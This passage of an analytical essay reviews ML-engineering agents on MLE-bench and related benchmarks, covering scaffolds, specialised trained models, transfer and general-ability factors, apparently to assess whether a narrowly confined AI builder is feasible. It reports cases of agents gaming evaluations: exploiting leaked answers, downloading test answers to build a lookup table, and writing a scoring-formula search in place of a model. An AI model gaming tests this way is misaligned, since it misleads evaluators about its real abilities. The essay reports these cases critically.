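| February 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 80.3% | 57.9% | 42.2% | 61.3% |
| February 2026 | Disarray (used known leaks) | Four models together | 90.9% | 72.8% | 71.1% | 77.8% |

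The early agents did slightly better on High contests than on Medium ones, so a contest that takes engineers a long time isn't necessarily hard for an agent. Later agents made most of their gains in the Medium and High groups, where the first agents had little success.

Newer agents score higher. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, November 2026) reported 70.7% with 24 hours and 76.0% with 48, the highest score on the full benchmark for an agent that gets no feedback from the test set. The difference is between 53 and 57 contests, with a single run at each time limit, so part of the gain could be luck. The agent codes with Gemini 3.5 Flash, yet at 24 hours it tied with AIBuildAI-2, which runs on a heavier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The agent in *ScienceFlow* (2026) scored 70.2% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. None of these agents used the strongest models available by then, so higher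 scores are probably possible.

Small differences between these scores mean little. ScienceFlow's 70.2% is its agent's average for a single run. Counting every contest in which the agent won a medal at least once in three runs would give 54 of 75, or 72.0%. MLEvolve stops after 12 hours and works on three branches at once, while other agents take a day or more on different processors. *Praxist* (2026) reports its results separately from the public leaderboard because leaderboard entries follow different rules for running and averaging.

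### Changing the model or the scaffold

Some entries share a model or a scaffold, so comparing them gives a loose estimate of how much the other contributes. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Famou-Agent scored 43.6% in its first version and 59.6% in version 2.0, a gain of about 16 points from the new scaffold. Moving version 2.0 to the newer Gemini 3 Pro added about 5 points, bringing it to 64.4%. R&D-Agent gained more from a new model, improving by 13 points when GPT-5 replaced o1-preview, with half the running time. Developers may also have changed other things between entries.

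Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, made a more controlled comparison on 30 of the contests, running two models with the same scaffold and eight graphics processors. After 24 hours, the medal rate was 57.8% with Gemini 3.0 Pro and 72.2% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with a standard error of about five percentage points. After three hours, Gemini 3.1 Pro had already nearly matched Gemini 3.0 Pro's 24-hour result.

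They also found that extra processors now help if the scaffold coordinates them. With Gemini 3.0 Pro, one processor gave 41.1% and eight gave 57.8%. Eight gave only 45.9% when their agents started afresh each time instead of building on one another's solutions. With N processors and t hours, the average percentile rank (the share of human entries that the agent beats) followed the formula 100g/(g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1), with logarithms to base 10. Under this formula, each further processor adds less than the one before. After 24 hours, g is about 1.35 for one processor and 2.81 for eight, which gives percentiles of about 57 and 74.

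Several groups have instead kept the model and changed the scaffold. Du and colleagues found that a small model, Nex-N2.5-mini, won medals in 36.4% of MLE-bench Lite contests with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding tool, and 47.0% with their own ML engineering scaffold. *AiScientist*, the scaffold in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), reached 81.8% on Lite with both Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-5. The best rival scaffold in the same tests reached 77.3% with Gemini 3 Flash and 65.2% with GLM-5. Models that score the same with a good scaffold can thus score differently with a weaker one, so the score can't be divided into fixed contributions from the model and the scaffold.

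### What the scaffold's designers contribute

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, analyse AIDE's components to find out why it works. They treat an agent as a search through versions of a program. A search policy picks which version to work on next, and operators create or change versions, mostly by prompting the model. AIDE's policy is greedy, so it continues from the version with the best validation score. Its operators draft a new solution, debug a broken one or improve a working one, and a memory operator summarises earlier attempts.

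The researchers first kept these operators and tried more elaborate policies. Monte Carlo tree search sometimes returns to a less promising version in case it leads somewhere better, and evolutionary search keeps a population of versions and creates new ones from them. Neither policy gave any real advantage. Removing the memory also made almost no difference.

They then rewrote the operators. The new prompts call for simple solutions at first and more complex ones as attempts accumulate. When the model drafts or improves a solution, the prompt includes only earlier attempts that started from the same point, which encourages the model to try something different. When it debugs, the prompt includes the whole chain of earlier fixes, so that the model doesn't keep making and undoing the same change. With DeepSeek R1 and greedy search, the new operators raised the medal rate on Lite from 39.8%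 to 45.5%. Tree search now did slightly better than greedy search, with a medal rate of about 47%.

The computing environment affected scores more than the operators or the policy did. On Lite, AIDE with o1-preview scored 35.2% in Chan and colleagues' report and 45.9% in Toledo and colleagues' environment, which had more software installed and a more powerful graphics processor. Changes unrelated to the agent's skill can therefore add ten points.

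The new operators contain advice that a supervisor might give a student, and none of it is specific to a competition's subject. A simple scaffold can also do well. In *FML-bench* (2026), which compared six agents on 18 ML research tasks, a simple greedy agent nearly matched the best one, which used tree search.

Chen, Peng and colleagues built a fuller research procedure into their scaffold. Before writing a solution, the agent lists the problems most likely to limit its score, looks for evidence of them in the data, and searches the web and research papers for remedies. It gives each remedy a confidence between 0 and 1, then tests one change at a time. If the score improves by as much as the agent predicted, it keeps the change and raises its confidence. Otherwise it reverts to the earlier version. On Lite, this agent won medals in 89.4% of attempts, against 56.1% for a version with the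 same models that tracked only its code and scores. The two versions already differed in their first complete solutions, which earned medals in 57.6% and 10.6% of attempts respectively.

One of the harder contests shows how the procedure works. Entrants have to turn drawings of molecules into a text notation, and they are scored on how many single-character edits each answer needs to be correct. The agent found that shrinking the drawings to a standard size blurred the chemical bonds, and that one wrong atom count could spoil the rest of the text. It cropped the drawings and processed them at a higher resolution, which cut the average error on its validation data from more than 15 edits to 4.61. It then used chemistry software to check the proposed molecules, which cut the error to 1.73. The result won a bronze medal. None of the earlier agents that Chen, Peng and colleagues checked had won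 a medal in this contest.

*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) also finds that one model's results varied greatly with the scaffold, and concludes that such gains come from the scaffold's design and not from the model's own reasoning. That conclusion seems too strong for the molecule contest. The scaffold's designers supplied a general procedure, but the model had to fill it in with facts about drawings, bonds and notation, some of which it may have looked up.

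The scaffold experiments give some support to the technical-core hypothesis, since people can write down part of the skill once and reuse it across many subjects. But all of these experiments used general language models, so they don't show that the same procedure would work with a model that knew little outside computing.

### Deciding which result to trust

Toledo and colleagues found that choosing an agent's final entry by test score instead of validation score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points. In runs of up to 90 hours, validation scores kept rising while test scores eventually got worse. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, in which the agent adapts its choices to chance features of the validation data.

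Hambardzumyan and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, later found a different cause. In the earlier set-up, the agent could split the data differently for each version and report its own score, so a lucky split or a bug could look like an improvement. Some bugs produced perfect validation scores whatever the split. AIRA2 therefore fixes the split in advance. It gives the agent 80% of the labelled data for training, uses 10% to guide the search and keeps 10% for choosing the final version. A separate program scores each version, using labels the agent can't see. With this arrangement, the medal rate reached 61.1% after 72 hours, compared with 47.5% without it.

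AIRA2's designers thus made some of the research judgements that MLE-bench leaves to the agent. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect future agents to make reliable data splits themselves.

The model still had to interpret what it saw. In the contest on magnetic interactions between atoms, AIRA2 added a second quantity for its network to predict, and the score got worse. A greedy policy would probably have dropped the idea. The agent found that training had taken only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed and that the network was still improving, so it trained a larger network for longer. This won a bronze medal, and later changes raised the result to gold. Research judgement includes distinguishing a bad idea from a good idea that was poorly tested, but one example that the researchers picked can't show how often the agent does this.

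### Leaked answers and remembered solutions

Some MLE-bench contests accidentally include data that reveals test answers. In one, entrants predict whether a request for a free pizza will succeed, and a field with the giver's username reveals the outcome. Files in contests on gesture recognition, smartphone location and kidney images also leak information about the answers. The leaderboard marks recent entries whose developers say their agent used such leaks. An unmarked entry may still have benefited from a leak if its developers didn't notice.

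Disarray's 77.8% score has this mark. The four contests above could add at most 5.3 points to a score over 75 contests, much less than Disarray's 16-point lead over MLEvolve. The rest of the lead may come from its use of four models together, or from other leaks. Agents don't always find a leak. In 20 runs of the pizza contest, Toledo and colleagues' agent with OpenAI's o3 never won a gold medal, though the leaked field makes perfect predictions easy.

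Remembered solutions are harder to detect. Kaggle winners often publish their methods, and a model may have read them in training. Chan and colleagues measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each contest by the average probability it gave to each token in the contest's main page and five most popular discussion posts. They found no correlation between familiarity and performance. They also rewrote all 75 contest descriptions to hide where the contests came from. GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.4% with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals.

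These results are reassuring about GPT-4o but provide little evidence about newer models. GPT-4o may have been too weak at engineering to carry out a winning method even if it remembered one. A stronger model might also recognise a contest from its data, however the description is worded. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that longer searches could simply give a model more chances to recall a published solution.

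Some newer agents deliberately search for published methods. The agent in *KompeteAI* (Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2025) retrieves ideas from research papers and from winning solutions to similar Kaggle contests. Chen, Peng and colleagues counted how many of the Kaggle winners' techniques their own agent adopted in five very hard contests, and found that solutions using more of them tended to score higher. Finding known methods is a normal part of engineering, but success that relies on them is weaker evidence that an agent could handle a problem with no published solution.

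It can also be hard to tell research from cheating. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent ML research, and it beat the best published result on 11. When they read the code, they found problems with five of these successes. On a set of finance questions, the agent had downloaded the test answers and built a lookup table, which earned a perfect score.

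Kulibaba and colleagues proposed Kompete-bench, a set of recent contests that models are less likely to have seen in training. They also object that MLE-bench compares agents' scores on rebuilt test sets with human scores on the original ones. If a rebuilt set is slightly easier, an agent can earn a medal with a solution that would have narrowly missed one on the original. KompeteAI beat rival agents on both benchmarks, so its lead probably doesn't depend entirely on old contests. But memorized solutions could raise every agent's MLE-bench score without changing their ranking. A better test of contamination is whether the same agent does worse on new contests than on old ones of equal difficulty.

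### What a medal measures

An agent's medal reflects the combination of its model, scaffold, hardware and running time. It shows that this combination can produce a strong model for a well-defined problem, but not that the language model would do as well in another scaffold. By contrast, we can reasonably expect a person who wins a Kaggle medal to do well at similar work elsewhere, because they bring their methods and judgement with them.

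The average medal rate also obscures large differences between contests. Toledo and colleagues ran their agent with o3 20 times on each of the 22 Lite contests, and it won medals in 55% of runs on average. It won medals in at least 85% of runs in eight contests, in none of the runs in five, and at rates in between in the other nine. An agent could improve substantially on the five where it won none and still not win a medal.

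Leaderboards with few teams or closely bunched scores also distort MLE-bench results. *MLE-World* (2026) points out that only 50 teams entered a contest on detecting insults, so finishing in the top five earns gold. That contest supplied 17 of the 31 golds in the paper's experiments, which covered 17 contests. On some other leaderboards, the median score is very close to the top score, so a tiny improvement can move an entry past hundreds of teams. In one of these contests, every medal that Toledo and colleagues' agent won was gold.

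For these reasons, both *MLE-World* and Hambardzumyan and colleagues prefer percentile rank, which gives credit for progress below the medal line. The choice of metric can reverse the ranking of two agents. On the 30 contests that Hambardzumyan and colleagues used, CobraAgent won medals in 78.9% of attempts and AIRA2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro in 72.2%. But AIRA2 beat 81.5% of human entries on average, while CobraAgent beat 72.7%, and AIRA2 won gold more than twice as often.

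## How far specialised systems get on ML engineering

The agents on the MLE-bench leaderboard run on general language models, so their medals can't show whether ML engineering requires such a model. Systems with less general knowledge, or with training aimed at ML engineering, are a better test. Those with the least general knowledge predate language models and work only with numbers.

### Search programs that know nothing about the world

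Automated machine learning (AutoML) uses a search program to make some of an engineer's choices. People list the settings the program may change, such as the number of layers in a network, and give each a range. The program chooses a value for every setting, trains a model, records the score, and uses the results so far to choose the next combination.

Search programs differ mainly in how they use those records. Random search ignores them. The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) estimates which values are common among its good trials and rare among its bad ones, then tries more of them. CMA-ES draws new trials from a probability distribution over promising combinations of settings, described by a centre, a width and a table of how the settings vary together. It then shifts and reshapes the distribution to fit the results. All three programs treat a layer count only as a number, without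 using any knowledge of what layers do.

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares these programs with several language models at improving the training of a small language model with about 50 million parameters. The task comes from autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's project in which an agent edits training code. Each trial trained the small model for five minutes, and each method had three runs of 24 hours of training time. The score is the average number of bits the small model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Karpathy's original settings score about 0.991.

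| Method | What it could change | Best score (average of three runs) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | The training code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The training code | 0.9770 | 5% |

When Qwen3.5-27B could change only the 14 settings, it did worse than random search because it made tiny changes and soon settled in one small region. Two other methods based on the same model explored widely but ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of their trials. Both had access to the record of every earlier failure, yet they failed about as often as random search.

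Claude Opus 4.6 could rewrite the whole training script but only tied with TPE. Their results differed by 0.0002, much less than the variation between runs. Opus 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models, and a newer one might find code changes that adjusting the settings can't reproduce. Still, TPE's result shows that tuning a fixed list of settings does not require broad knowledge.

The list of settings came from people. Karpathy wrote the training script, chose the data and the score, and put the main settings in named constants. Ferreira and colleagues wrote a program to collect those constants automatically, but they set the ranges by hand, which they acknowledge takes some knowledge of the field. For example, a range of 4 to 24 layers already rules out most of the bad choices.

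The study also tested a hybrid called Centaur, in which CMA-ES proposes every trial. On 30% of trials, a language model is given CMA-ES's internal state and can override the proposal, which it nearly always does. With Opus 4.6, Centaur scored 0.9739, the best result in the study. Even here, the language model probably helped through its knowledge of training neural networks, which a specialised system could also have.

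Neural architecture search applies the same idea to the structure of a network. Some of the 14 settings already concern structure, including the number of layers and how much earlier text each layer can use. A fuller search starts from a set of building blocks and rules for connecting them. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) describes two common strategies. Bayesian optimisation, of which TPE is one version, fits a statistical model to past trials and uses it to pick the next one. Gradient-based search typically puts every candidate block into one large network, gives each block an adjustable weight and trains those weights along with the rest of the network. The blocks with the largest weights make up the final design.

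Such searches had found new network components by 2019, as Drexler acknowledged, but they can only choose from the blocks they are given. Fang, Han and colleagues (2025) add in *MLZero* that conventional AutoML struggles with mixed types of data and often needs experts to define the workflow in advance or tune it by hand. Programs without general knowledge therefore do well only at the parts of ML engineering that people have already reduced to a list of options.

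### A language model in charge of the tools

MLZero, from Amazon Web Services, uses language models to do some of the work that AutoML left to experts. It starts with a folder of raw files and a short description of the task. Its agents group the files, write code to inspect samples, identify the type of problem and choose a suitable ML library. Some of these libraries, such as AutoGluon, are AutoML systems themselves. The agents then look up condensed tutorials for the library, write a program and run it. If the program crashes, another agent summarises the error and suggests a fix.

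Fang and colleagues tested MLZero on 25 raw datasets, three times each. It produced valid results in 92.0% of runs, and in 69.3% without the external libraries. AIDE, the Kaggle scaffold from the first MLE-bench tests, produced valid results in only 25.3% of runs, although it had produced valid entries for 81% of the MLE-bench Lite contests. The models and time limits differed between the two tests, but MLE-bench's clean files and documentation probably explain part of AIDE's better result there.

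The researchers then replaced MLZero's language model with Llama 3.1 8B, which has only 8 billion parameters. They report that this version still beat full-size rivals, and its average rank was better, at 5.14 against 5.76 for OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI with a strong reasoning model. But it produced a valid result in only 45.3% of runs, compared with 69.3% for Codex CLI.

The small model matched the full version at classifying forest cover and sorting documents in five languages, but it had no valid results on any of the three forecasting tasks, the three tasks of marking objects in images or the two search tasks. For standard problems, the library seems to contain most of the skill needed, and the language model mainly has to pass it the data in the right form. This fits the technical-core hypothesis, because experts had put part of the skill into software that a weak model could use.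 It doesn't show that a narrow model would do as well, since Llama 3.1 8B is a general model despite its size.

### One small model for each contest

MLZero leaves the language model's parameters unchanged. The alternative is to train the model on ML engineering, often by reinforcement learning, which gives the model's attempts numerical rewards and makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one.

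In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 12 MLE-bench contests. For each contest, the model wrote a plan and a program, and the researchers ran the program and used its score as the reward. Training took one to three days per contest on eight GPUs.

The training had to correct for a bias towards quick programs. If the model writes a program with probability p and the program takes d seconds to run, T seconds of training yield about pT/d results from it. Suppose the model is equally likely to write a program that takes 1 second and one that takes 100. The quick program produces 100 results for each one from the slow program, so it has far more influence on training, even if the slow one scores better. In the contest about requests for free pizza,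 ordinary training soon led the model to write only very simple programs that ran in under a second.

Duration-aware updates multiply the effect of each result by the program's running time d, so a program's total influence becomes (pT/d) × d = pT. Its influence then depends on how often the model chose the program and how well the program scored, but not on how long it ran. With this correction, the model tried slower and better methods, although its programs still tended to get faster as training went on.

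Sparse rewards caused another problem. A program that trains a good model but saves its predictions in the wrong place scores no better than one that can't open the data. In a contest to find the phrase that carries a tweet's sentiment, the model stopped doing machine learning and wrote a program that used the contest's scoring formula to search the test text for phrases.

Yang and colleagues therefore gave partial credit. A program that fails completely earns −10, and each stage it completes before crashing, such as loading the data or training a model, adds 0.1. A valid entry earns its actual score, usually between −1 and 1. A separate copy of the language model adds print statements to the program to mark each stage, and a script checks which messages appear in the output. This copy stays fixed during training, because a model that wrote its own progress messages could learn to print them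 without doing the work.

According to the paper, the trained model beat larger models that were only prompted on 8 of the 12 contests, and improved on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by an average of 22%. But in the results table, it leads every rival on only 7. One of those is the insult-detection contest, where none of the large models produced a valid entry with the same scaffold.

Several choices in the design favoured the small model:

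- Yang and colleagues used only contests where the untrained model could already produce at least one valid solution in 128 tries, since otherwise it would have had nothing to learn from.
- They trained a separate copy for each contest and did not test whether practice on one contest helps with another.
- The reward came from the benchmark's own grader, so the model learned from its scores on the test answers. The final result was also the best of 128 programs according to that grader. The larger models had no such feedback.
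- The rivals were models from 2024, which had won few medals in the first MLE-bench tests.

The small model also beat those models without producing especially good solutions. Fang and colleagues list the medal thresholds for eight of the 12 contests. By those thresholds, the small model's average scores would have earned two medals and fallen below the median human entry three times. In a leaf identification contest, its error was 0.124, far lower than Claude's 0.436 but higher than the median entrant's 0.108.

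The experiment shows that a small model can find decent solutions to some contests if it can practise on them for days with the answers available. This is more like a long search for one good program than learning a skill that the model could apply to a new problem.

*Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) later trained a 4-billion-parameter model with rewards that favour faster programs. Each program's reward is reduced by its running time multiplied by an estimate of the reward per second of the best programs so far. Under this rule alone, a program that crashed at once would lose almost nothing, so every failure is penalised as if it had run for the full time limit, and loses a further 10. Across the 22 Lite contests, excluding the highest and lowest results, this model scored 19.2% better on average than one trained by ordinary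 reinforcement learning for the same time.

In one of Tian and Yang's examples, the model had to identify which author wrote a passage of horror fiction. It used a simple method based on word counts, which ran in 5 seconds and had an error of 0.469. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote a more elaborate program, which took 13 seconds and had an error of 0.727. The median human entry had a lower error than both, at 0.419. They compared their model only with ordinary reinforcement learning, so the result is better evidence about training methods than about how small specialists compare with large general models.

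### One model for many contests

A system that is useful for building AI has to handle problems it hasn't practised on. In *AceGRPO*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a single 30-billion-parameter model on 134 competitions, after removing 68 others that overlap with MLE-bench, and tested it on MLE-bench Lite.

Their method saves every program the model writes as a possible starting point for more practice. Crashed programs become debugging exercises, and working ones become exercises in improvement. The model tries each exercise eight times, and training compares each reward with the average of the eight. If all eight are the same, the comparison gives no training signal. The method therefore ranks exercises by learnability, which is roughly the standard deviation of the rewards multiplied by (1 − their mean), and is 0 when all the rewards are the same. If four attempts earn 0 and four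 earn 0.8, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.4, and the learnability is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

The resulting model, Ace-30B, won medals in 51.5% of attempts, up from 27.3% before training. It beat much larger open models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 at 39.4%, and came close to GPT-5.2 at 56.1%. Its medal rate had a standard deviation of almost nine points between runs.

Some of the gain came from reliability. The share of valid entries rose from 84.8% to 100%, and the model needed fewer than four steps to produce its first valid entry, down from more than 18. But if the extra valid entries had won medals at the old rate, the overall medal rate would have reached only about 32%, so most of the gain must have come from better solutions.

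Cai and colleagues also trained a copy of the original model to imitate 14,000 examples from Ace-30B's training runs. It reached only 36.4%, so successful examples alone taught less than practice with feedback. Ace-30B's result is much better evidence of a general ML engineering skill than results from training on one contest at a time, because the test contests were new to it. However, the training and test contests were all Kaggle-style, with the data and metric supplied.

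### How MLExpert reached 72.7%

MLExpert, the model from the bird-sound example, is the strongest of these specialised systems. Du and colleagues started with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at each step. They trained it in three stages and measured its medal rate on MLE-bench Lite after each stage.

| Stage | What the model learned from | Medal rate afterwards | Gain | Share of total gain |
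|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Broad pretraining | 37.9% | – | – |
| General agent training | Recorded runs of coding and tool use | 47.0% | 9 points | 26% |
| ML demonstrations | 636 recorded runs by larger models | 62.1% | 15 points | 43% |
| Reinforcement learning | Its own experiments | 72.7% | 11 points | 30% |

These shares depend on the order of the stages, since ML demonstrations might have helped more or less if they had come first. The first share is also the least certain, because the starting model's rate has a standard error of more than five points. Still, about three-quarters of the gain came from the two stages that concentrated on ML and scientific experiments, so practice at this kind of work clearly matters. But the model was already winning medals in 47.0% of attempts before either of those stages, almost two-thirds of its final rate.

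The demonstrations came from two larger general models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max. Of the 636 runs, 412 were attempts at ML competitions and 224 were scientific experiments based on papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Du and colleagues excluded tasks that overlap with their test sets and competition runs that never reached a reasonable place on the leaderboard. If a run's later entries were clearly worse than its best one, they cut it off soon after the best entry, which kept the teachers' recoveries in MLExpert's training data but removed their long declines.

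In the last stage, the model ran its own experiments. A single result may depend on many earlier decisions, such as how to read the data, which model to try and how to fix a bug. Du and colleagues group all the decisions since the previous result into a window and give them the same reward:

- −1 if the model's actions cause a crash
- −0.6 if nothing crashes but there is no entry to score
- −0.4 for a valid entry without a medal
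- 1 for bronze or silver
- 2 for gold

A valid entry gains another 0.2 if it beats the last valid one and loses 0.2 if it is worse. This scheme lets training continue while a 12-hour run is still in progress. The details of the training made a large difference. Two standard forms of reinforcement learning, starting from the same medal rate of 62.1%, lowered it to 56.1% and 60.6%.

MLExpert's 72.7% matches three much larger models, GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and GPT-5.5, in the same scaffold, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached 77.3%. This ranking is rough because Du and colleagues ran each of the larger models only once, and one contest changes a score by 4.5 points. MLExpert also won gold less often than some of them, in 50.0% of contests compared with 63.6% for Kimi-K3. It reached 69.7% in Claude Code, a scaffold it had not trained with, so most of its skill carried over.

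However, MLExpert's medal rate is well below the best result on these contests, the 89.4% that Chen, Peng and colleagues' agent reached with general models and an elaborate research procedure. That agent's scaffold might also help MLExpert, but nobody has yet published a run combining the two.

### Which skills carried over

If ML engineering is a closed skill, training on it should help with new ML tasks and little else. Du and colleagues tested MLExpert on three other kinds of task, which resemble its training to varying degrees.

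The most distant was agent design, in which MLExpert had four hours to write a scaffold that would help a small fixed model, GPT-4.1-nano, answer questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. It could change the prompts, have the small model check its work, or combine several answers by vote. MLExpert developed the scaffold on the 2025 questions, and Du and colleagues then tested it on questions from three other years.

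| Who designed the scaffold | Accuracy on the other years | Calls to the small model per question |
|---|---|---|
| No design (one plain query) | 20.0% | 1.0 |
| The untrained starting model | 23.3% | 5.7 |
| MLExpert before reinforcement learning | 38.1% | 3.5 |
| MLExpert | 43.7% | 8.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0% | 8.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 48.1% | 9.4 |

A simple vote over five answers reached only 24.8%, so MLExpert's advantage can't come just from querying the model more often. The description of MLExpert's training data doesn't mention scaffold design, so this result is the best evidence of transfer. But each model designed only one final scaffold, and another attempt might have gone better or worse.

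The second kind of task came from MLS-Bench, where a system has to improve one component of an algorithm. The training data don't seem to include tasks of this form either. MLExpert averaged 0.425 on 12 selected tasks, compared with 0.322 for the starting model. It did better than the starting model on ten tasks, tied on one and did worse on one.

Four tasks accounted for about 87% of this gain. The tasks were to choose the order in which a language model fills in missing words, learn to control a system by trial and error, search for good compromises between several goals, and work out which variables cause others. The starting model had scored below 0.17 on all four. On the seven tasks where it had scored at least 0.36, the average gain was only about 0.02. Training seems to have helped MLExpert much more where the starting model had done badly than where it already had a reasonable method.

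The most striking results came from NatureBench Lite, a set of ten scientific tasks built from published papers. A model surpasses a paper if it improves on the published result by more than 10%. The starting model surpassed none of the papers, while MLExpert surpassed five, as many as GLM-5.3. However, more than a third of MLExpert's demonstrations were scientific tasks that Du and colleagues had built in the same way from different papers in the same family of journals. In addition, the result comes from a single run on ten tasks.

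All three kinds of task have a fixed metric that a program can compute, and the model improves its score by writing code and running experiments. The results therefore fit both the closed-skill and technical-core hypotheses. To separate the two, Du and colleagues would have had to test MLExpert on work where the solver must decide what to measure, or on long jobs unrelated to ML.

In the first training stage, ordinary coding and tool use seem to have improved the medal rate before any special training in ML, which is slight evidence that the skill is not strictly closed. A supporter of the closed-skill hypothesis can reasonably reply that coding is part of ML engineering, but the skill is then wider than building models, and many other jobs use it.

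### Small models are not narrow models

A 35-billion-parameter specialist equals much larger models at ML engineering, but a model's size doesn't measure the breadth of its knowledge. The result therefore doesn't show that the larger models' extra knowledge is unnecessary, or that a confined builder is feasible.

All the trained specialists began as general language models. Pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, teaches a model to predict text on nearly every subject. Even the smallest of them, Qwen2.5-3B, could already read a contest's description and write a program in answer to it. MLExpert's 636 demonstrations probably taught its model how to use what it had learned in pretraining, for example by running another experiment instead of stopping early. They are too few to have taught it English, programming, statistics and the main ideas of machine learning.

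When GLM-5.2, one of MLExpert's teacher models, chooses a method for a medical contest, it may draw on medical knowledge. MLExpert learns to imitate the choice, and could pick up useful habits this way without the knowledge behind them. Even if MLExpert itself proved to have little medical knowledge, its training would still have depended on a model with a lot of it.

*Sage-A1.5* (2026) shows how wide a range of skills a model of this size can learn. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where several of MLExpert's developers also work, trained separate 35-billion-parameter teachers for different fields. The ML engineering teacher started from the same model as MLExpert and matched its medal rate. The laboratory then trained one student model to learn from all the teachers. As the student worked, the teacher for the relevant field gave its probabilities for each next word, and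 training moved the student's probabilities towards them.

The combined model won medals in 65.2% of attempts on MLE-bench Lite, compared with the ML teacher's 72.7%. It also scored 81.0% on olympiad-level science problems, ahead of Kimi-K3, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and did well at web research and following instructions. A model with 35 billion parameters can therefore be good at ML engineering and many other things. The 7.5-point difference may result from combining so many skills or from the different training method. Either way, it doesn't show how much general knowledge ML engineering requires, because the ML teacher also had broad training.

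MLExpert therefore poses the same problem for confinement as any other specialist adapted from a foundation model. Its developers added training in ML engineering and did not try to remove the model's other abilities. Some of those abilities may have weakened, but the developers' tests don't cover this.

### An experiment that would test narrowness

To find out whether ML engineering needs broad knowledge, researchers would have to vary the breadth of a model's knowledge and keep everything else the same. They could pretrain two models from scratch with the same design, size and computing budget. One would be trained on ordinary broad text, and the other on code, mathematics, statistics and ML papers, with only enough everyday language to understand instructions. Both would then be trained with the same reinforcement learning on ML contests, without demonstrations from a general model.

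The researchers would also have to test the narrow model on history, medicine, politics and persuasion to check that it is narrow. Code and ML papers contain many incidental facts about the world, so filtering may remove less general knowledge than it seems to.

The best test contests would be new and in subjects the narrow model has barely encountered. Some should come with everything prepared, as in MLE-bench. Others should contain a trap that only someone with some knowledge of the subject would notice, such as scans from one patient appearing in both the training and validation data, with nothing to mark them as the same patient's. The closed-skill hypothesis predicts that the two models would do about equally well on both kinds of contest. The technical-core hypothesis predicts that the narrow model would keep up on the prepared contests but fall behind on the others, and the broad-competence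 hypothesis predicts that it would fall behind on both.

If the narrow model did badly, it might lack knowledge that the work requires, or it might have learned to reason less well because it had less text, and less varied text, to learn from. A third model, trained on a random sample of the broad text cut to the same size as the narrow collection, would help to separate these explanations. If that model also did badly, the small amount of text would be a likely cause.

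Pretraining several models is expensive, but they wouldn't have to match the best systems. The starting model for Ace-30B won medals in only 27.3% of attempts, and at that level a large difference between broad and narrow training would still be visible over enough runs. A cheaper experiment could use an existing general model and replace the meaningful names in each contest's data with arbitrary codes, so that "blood pressure" becomes "column 7". The drop in its score would show how much the model had relied on knowing what the data meant, but not whether a model could have learned ML engineering without such knowledge.

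## Do ML engineering scores rise with general ability?

Hundreds of language models already have scores on many of the same tests, and comparing those scores is a cheaper way to get evidence than training matched pairs of broad and narrow models. If ML engineering draws on broad competence, models that are good at it should also be good at chemistry questions and competition mathematics.

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise together, from 1 when they rise in perfect step, through 0 when they are unrelated, to −1 when one falls in perfect step as the other rises. Researchers who compare benchmarks often use Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on how the models rank on each benchmark. Epoch AI calculated it for each pair of benchmarks in a set drawn from its public collection and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such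 as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

### The one-factor model

The simplest explanation for such a pattern is that each model has a single general ability, which every test reflects to some degree:

z_ij = λ_j g_i + e_ij

- z_ij is the score of model i on test j, rescaled so that the scores on each test have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
- g_i is the general ability of model i, on a scale with the same average and standard deviation.
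- λ_j is the loading of test j, which is the correlation between scores on that test and general ability.
- e_ij is the part specific to the test. It includes skills that only this test draws on, along with luck and errors of measurement. The model assumes that it is unrelated to general ability and to the specific parts of other tests.

Under these assumptions, the correlation between tests j and k is λ_j × λ_k, so two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that general ability accounts for. If an ML engineering test had a loading of 0.8, general ability would account for 64% of the variation between models, and special skill and noise would account for the other 36%. An ML engineering test should have a low loading under the closed-skill hypothesis and a high one under the broad-competence hypothesis.

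Factor analysis estimates the loadings from a table of scores. When a single dimension accounts for much of the variation, researchers call it a general factor. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most between models. It doesn't separate variation that tests share from variation specific to each test, so the percentages of variation it explains aren't directly comparable with those from factor analysis.

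### A dominant factor, with little ML engineering in it

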